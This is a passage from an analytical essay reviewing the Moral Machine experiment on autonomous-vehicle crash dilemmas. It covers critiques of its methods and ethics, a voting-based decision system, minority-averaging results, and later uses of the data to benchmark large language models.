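Other experiments suggest that people may choose differently in virtual reality than when they read about a dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, found that 10% of people who read about the case would push him, while 63.3% of those who faced it in virtual reality did. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, lists a 40-person experiment on the ordinary trolley case in which 95% sacrificed one person to save more in virtual reality,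 compared with 76% in text.

Sütfeld and colleagues note that in such dilemmas the duty not to kill conflicts with the good of saving more people, while in traffic scenes people mostly compare victims. That could explain the difference. If so, the Moral Machine's figure for saving the greater number is less reliable than its figure for age, at least when the car has to swerve into somebody. But in both experiments virtual reality made people more willing to save the larger group, so the direction of the preference looks reliable.

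### Timing

The next objection is that it is too early to regulate. It draws on the Collingridge dilemma: regulators can't foresee what their rules will do while a technology is new, but once it is in wide use, advice comes too late. In 2020, fully autonomous cars still seemed a distant prospect, and the team accepted that it might be too soon for rules about crash dilemmas. But the team thought it was time to start collecting preferences, since that could take years.

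Cruise and Waymo won their approval in San Francisco less than three and a half years after the article appeared, and driverless taxis now operate in several American cities. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's published rates of injury and property-damage crashes are far below those of human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares the rules of the United Nations, the EU, Germany and Britain, and finds that the UN and EU rules centre on the absence of unreasonable risk. Such a standard limits the total danger but does not by itself determine the choice between Program A and Program B.

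The team was right not to wait. If it had started when driverless taxis were common, it would have missed the German law of 2021. But Collingridge's dilemma applies to opinions as well as rules. Several of the critics Krügel reviews expect people's views to change once they have experience of AVs, which would make early surveys a poor guide. The Moral Machine gathered its 40 million answers before driverless taxis carried paying passengers. The obvious remedy is to consult the public repeatedly, as the team proposes, but its published results amount to one round.

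### Distraction

Bonnefon and colleagues admit in their chapter that anyone who gives a public talk on any aspect of AVs can expect a question about the trolley problem, and that the dilemma threatens to crowd out more central matters such as overall safety. Critics also fear that carmakers will waste money on it.

The team's reply about money is persuasive. Awad and colleagues call it "absolutely true" that carmakers should concentrate on safety, and they propose that social scientists do the surveys instead. They also find it highly implausible that any carmaker would compromise safety to pay for philosophy. They have no inside knowledge of company budgets, but they are surely right that ethics takes up a tiny share.

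"Crowdsourcing Moral Machines" concedes that public attention to crash dilemmas could lead worried voters to push politicians into hasty rules, and it recommends more psychological studies in response. Those studies would help if they covered neglected questions, but another viral website about whom a car should kill would probably make the problem worse.

One such question is what a car should do after a collision, and the Cruise crash showed how much it matters. International rules have long told human drivers how to behave after an accident, but Krügel found no equivalent for AVs, and a 2020 proposal would have exempted them from the human rule. He, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe surveyed 1,138 Americans about the issue. Participants were substantially more inclined to favour a manoeuvre if the car would then stop, call the police and record the accident, even though this made no difference to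 who survived. The survey used a trolley-like dilemma, so the method itself need not be a distraction.

### Fear

The last objection is that the project might make people trust AVs less, even though the team wants to consult the public partly to build that trust. Psychologists have found that people overestimate a risk when it comes easily to mind or stirs strong feelings. The AV-Trolley, which shows pedestrians about to be killed, makes the risk of a crash both easier to recall and more upsetting.

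Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with 369 Americans recruited online. Half read three AV dilemmas and then answered four questions about self-driving cars: how excited they were, how afraid they were, how likely they were to buy one, and how safe they expected the cars to be. The other half answered the questions first. The main comparison covered only the 264 people who had not heard of the dilemmas before the study, 132 in each group.

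The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any question. They also calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how much better the data fit "no effect" than "some effect". These ranged from 7.4 for safety, which is fairly good evidence that the dilemmas did no harm, down to 2.2 for excitement. Sütfeld and colleagues follow the convention that anything below 3 is inconclusive. People who had read the dilemmas were about 0.4 points less excited on a seven-point scale. With groups this small, the test had about an even chance of missing a real drop of half a point.

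The team also asked all 369 participants how much they already knew about the dilemmas. Those who knew more liked AVs better, but mostly because they liked technology in general. After adjusting for that and for demographics, the researchers found almost no link between prior knowledge and attitudes toward AVs, except a slight association with feeling that AVs are safe.

These results answer the objection reasonably well for brief exposure to written dilemmas. They don't show what happens when people see the same scenes repeatedly, or when a dilemma comes with news of a real death. The Cruise crash is only indirect evidence about public trust, because officials, not the public, decided to revoke the licence. Still, a crash like that one is probably a greater threat to carmakers than a philosophical dilemma.

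## Whether the collected answers can guide machines

Most of the seven objections are about whether anyone should poll the public about crash dilemmas at all. Other critics doubt that the answers show what people want, or that they would carry moral weight if they did. One of these challenges appeared in *Nature* in March 2020, the same month as the team's article.

### Adding an option for equal treatment

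Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should treat both groups alike. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, argue that this restriction produced the apparent preferences for women, the young and the rich. For their first study, they surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked a separate question about each of the Moral Machine's dimensions except species. For example, some participants had to choose between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

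Among people forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. It was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The figure of 87.7% is surprising because visitors to the Moral Machine spared women only 56% of the time. This is likely because Moral Machine scenes also include traffic signals, passengers and a choice about swerving, so visitors who slightly favour women often decide on other grounds. When gender is the only difference in a forced choice, a slight preference is enough to decide it, so a huge majority can result from a weak preference.

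In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the team objects to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. The first two mention killing and the third does not. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described the third as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer participants would probably have chosen it.

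Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law. Awad and colleagues point out that the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. That is a large effect, but if age was among those questions, between 53% and 64% would still have chosen to ignore it.

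In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. Because the second car used all the personal features together, the result can't show how many people would accept a car that used age but not wealth.

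The team also had unpublished evidence. After thirteen decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each dimension should matter. The unlabelled midpoint meant equal treatment. Of the visitors who saw the page, more than 99% moved at least one slider, which gave the team 585,531 sets of answers. These confirmed the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for social status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the scenes. Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

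The sliders avoid the problem with the word "kill", but each started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices that person had just made, rather than in the middle. This may have influenced where people left them. The team found the same pattern among the sliders that people had moved. That helps, but someone who drags a slider away from one end may still stop short of the middle. The players were also self-selected, whereas Bigman and Gray's first samples resembled two national populations.

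Together, the studies narrow the dispute considerably. Both sides found that most people, when given that option, want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. Both also found substantial support for favouring people who obey the law, at least under Bigman and Gray's second wording. They disagree mainly about age, where the Moral Machine's results conflict most sharply with the German ethics code. A regulator who relied on the website would expect the code's rule on age to be unpopular, while one who relied on Bigman and Gray would expect most people to welcome it.

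The two methods also measure different things. Conjoint analysis estimates how much weight people give to age when it competes with numbers or lawfulness, which a series of separate questions cannot do. But a visitor who thought age irrelevant could show this only by ignoring it in scene after scene. Awad and colleagues argue that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true, but it is a lot to expect of people playing an online game. A direct question is a better way to find out whether people want software to use age at all, though wording sways the answers more easily and people may say what sounds respectable. The team accepts that people may not yet have settled preferences for either method to measure.

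### One crash and a rule for every crash

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that an extra option would not be enough, because the website asks the wrong question. Visitors judge what should happen in one crash, but the software will apply their answer everywhere. As she puts it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". For her, the right question is what kind of world a rule would create, and people can't see that by looking at crashes one at a time.

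Jaques's main example is a supermarket car park. Many people would spare a baby over an elderly person in a single case. If every car followed that rule, Jaques argues, children could run around safely while cars swerving to avoid them ran over elderly people, who would lose access to public places. She finds similar problems in other rules. If cars swerved on to the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars spared lawful pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers, they would be imposing the death penalty for a minor offence.

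The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone, which should be very rare at car park speeds. But the argument is much stronger for small risks, as in the team's own statistical trolley problem. If cars routinely gave children more room by passing closer to elderly people, more elderly people would eventually die. Jaques and the team therefore agree that the rule matters more than the single crash, but the website didn't ask about rules.

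Jaques's point about jaywalkers is less convincing. Someone dies in these scenes whatever the car does, and a person can favour the lawful pedestrian because the jaywalker helped create the danger, without thinking that anyone deserves to die. Jaques would rather change the road, with guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps leave the remaining cases to chance. The road changes are good ideas for planners, and chance at least treats people equally.

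The team's defence that public opinion should only inform experts does little to meet this objection. If visitors answered a question that no regulator faces, their answers are poor information for experts as well as a poor basis for law. A minister might still use them to anticipate the public reaction to a particular crash. Asking about policy directly may not be enough. Bigman and Gray asked all their participants how cars should be programmed, and those given only two options still gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine.

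### Popularity and permission

Jaques also denies that a majority's preference settles what is right, and notes that the American constitution protects minorities for this reason. Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin (2019) reach a similar verdict in their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The bioethicist John Harris (2019) goes further in *The Immoral Machine*, accusing the team of "breathtakingly reckless" assumptions about morality and the law.

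Harris attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team and thinks the experiment fails at every step. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they treat agreement among citizens as a moral licence. Fourth, this licence permits manufacturers to program cars that sacrifice people outside the vehicle to save those inside.

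He discusses two English cases. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves, and rejected their defence of necessity. In a case from 2000, the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins although the weaker twin would die, but said its judgment set no precedent. English courts have thus been very reluctant to let anyone kill one innocent person to save others, and a survey would not change that.

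The 2020 article has a good answer to the last two steps of Harris's argument. Since experts may overrule the public, public agreement alone does not make a rule acceptable. The data would not support his final step anyway, since visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. His second step is more accurate, because the team hopes that matching rules to preferences will help people to accept AVs. The legal cases bind manufacturers more than parliaments, which can change the law within constitutional limits and may reasonably consult the public first.

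Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make a more careful version of the moral objection in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They accept treating the Moral Machine as a summary of preferences, but object to inferring from the summary alone what a car ought to do, because a description of what people prefer doesn't imply what is right. Adding the premise that machines ought to follow observed preferences makes the argument valid, but the premise is false, as societies that condoned slavery show.

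The team needs only the weaker premise that regulators should take public preferences into account, which is much easier to defend. But experts had already shaped the public's input by choosing which characters to show. Kim and colleagues also point out that the designers left out race, which makes the results inaccurate if the aim was to describe a culture's values. If the designers meant to avoid building prejudice into cars, they had already made an ethical judgment, and they should explain why they didn't apply the same test to the other preferences. The Moral Machine did include homeless people, and Jaques argues that showing such a label with little other information invites people to choose from bias.

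### A system that takes the vote

Three of the article's five authors, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, had earlier helped to design software that would make ethical decisions based on the public's answers. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a car could settle a dilemma by consulting a model of what the voters prefer. The paper, presented at a conference in 2018, was the first publication to use the Moral Machine's data. It drew on 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

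The system describes each possible outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*. They record how many of each of the twenty characters would be affected, the total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, the software estimates a matching list of weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, *β·x*. The model allows for some randomness in people's answers, so the probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

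P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into near certainty. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

Consulting 1.3 million models in an emergency would take too long, so the researchers average the weights in advance into one summary model. When a dilemma arises, the car can quickly score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, given this summary model, that outcome would be a winner under a wide range of familiar voting rules.

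In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a much slower vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models are accurate, let alone that the winner is right. The researchers concede that an average of about 14 choices per person may be too few for accurate models, though they call the system's decisions "credible".

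The system also turns slight preferences into fixed rules. If the average weights favour women by any margin, the car will save the woman every time two outcomes differ only in gender, although the website's visitors saved her only slightly more than half the time. Jaques warns about this kind of effect, which no voter chose.

As a safeguard, the proposal would have the car use the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no legal rule dictated what to do. The researchers also want to add ethical principles over time, with the vote as a fallback where those principles don't resolve the dilemma.

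The voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article, which leaves the final decision to experts. Experts can write rules for the system beforehand, but where those rules don't apply, the public's average preference decides and nobody reviews the decision. German law leaves open whether a car may save the greater number, so the vote would settle that question. To comply with the rest of that law, someone would first have to remove age, gender and status from the model. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should count.

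The paper is most fairly read as showing what is technically possible, and the article as setting out what the team recommends. According to the paper, the website was originally meant to study how people decide, and the idea of automating decisions came later. But the data were used for automation before the main results were published, so it is reasonable to worry that input could turn into replacement.

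Some of the same researchers later used the method in a more promising setting, to help a Pittsburgh charity decide where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom made up to 100 choices each. They knew the problem well and had a stake in the outcome, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### What averaging does to minorities

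In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study what happens when the voters belong to two groups with different values. In their simplified model, everyone in a group has the same weights, and they count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population.

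If the minority is a quarter of the population and the groups disagree about half of all possible dilemmas, the model's decisions match the minority's view in about 20% of the disputes. That share falls to about 9% when they disagree about five-sixths of the dilemmas, so the minority loses a larger share of disputes when its values differ more from the majority's.

The result gets worse if people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Whenever the contest reaches a stable outcome in which neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. (No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.)

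That danger was remote for the Moral Machine, whose visitors had little reason to exaggerate because their answers would not control any cars. It would become serious if a government announced that it would use the next survey to program real cars. The result for honest voters is less damning than it sounds, because a majority vote between the same two groups would give the minority nothing.

Feffer and colleagues find no easy fix. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then always wins. Following the preferences of one person chosen at random gives the minority its proportional share, but few people would accept life-and-death decisions made by lottery. Proportional influence may also be the wrong goal. If three-quarters of people wanted cars to discriminate against disabled people, a fair system would not let them win three-quarters of the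 time. The researchers recommend discussion between the groups as well as better voting methods, which is closer to the 2020 article's approach than to the voting system's.

### A yardstick for language models

The data have since also been used as a benchmark for judging how machines behave, a use the philosopher Travis LaCroix criticised in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). A benchmark in machine learning is a set of data with a way to score a system's performance on it. This works for recognising pictures because there is a right answer, but a moral dilemma has no agreed right answer. Philosophers designed such cases to find out why people's intuitions differ. A high score therefore means only that a machine agrees with the people in the survey. LaCroix fears that companies will nevertheless advertise such machines as ethical.

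Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that the data could be the right tool in that case, but objects that researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. His criticism is also relevant to society in the loop, which would check machines against the public's expectations. Such a check can be useful as long as nobody assumes that a machine that passes it is acting rightly.

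Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) used the Moral Machine in this way in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They put thousands of the scenes to 52 models, calculated an AMCE for each of the nine dimensions and measured how far each model's answers were from the human results. Many models had the same preferences as people, but much stronger. Versions of GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, which means they spared the humans or the larger group at least 95% of the time.

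*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations. Larger models were generally closer to the human answers, and a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21%. Takemoto says the measure reflects agreement with the survey's mostly Western participants, not a universal moral standard.

The caution matters, because the measure can penalise good behaviour. A model that copied the visitors exactly would have a distance of 0. A model that copied them in everything else but ignored age, gender, fitness and status would have a distance of about 0.63:

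√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.63.

The second model would be closer to German law. On gender, fitness and status, it would also be closer to what the visitors said they wanted when they used sliders.

It also matters which humans the models are compared with. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) found that models changed their answers when researchers gave them demographic identities. The forced choice also causes the same trouble with machines as with people. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models at first often refused to answer the dilemmas. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-answer dilemmas. People and most of the fifteen models tested chose the compromise most often. Regulators writing rules for cars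 usually have a compromise available, though a car with failed brakes may not.
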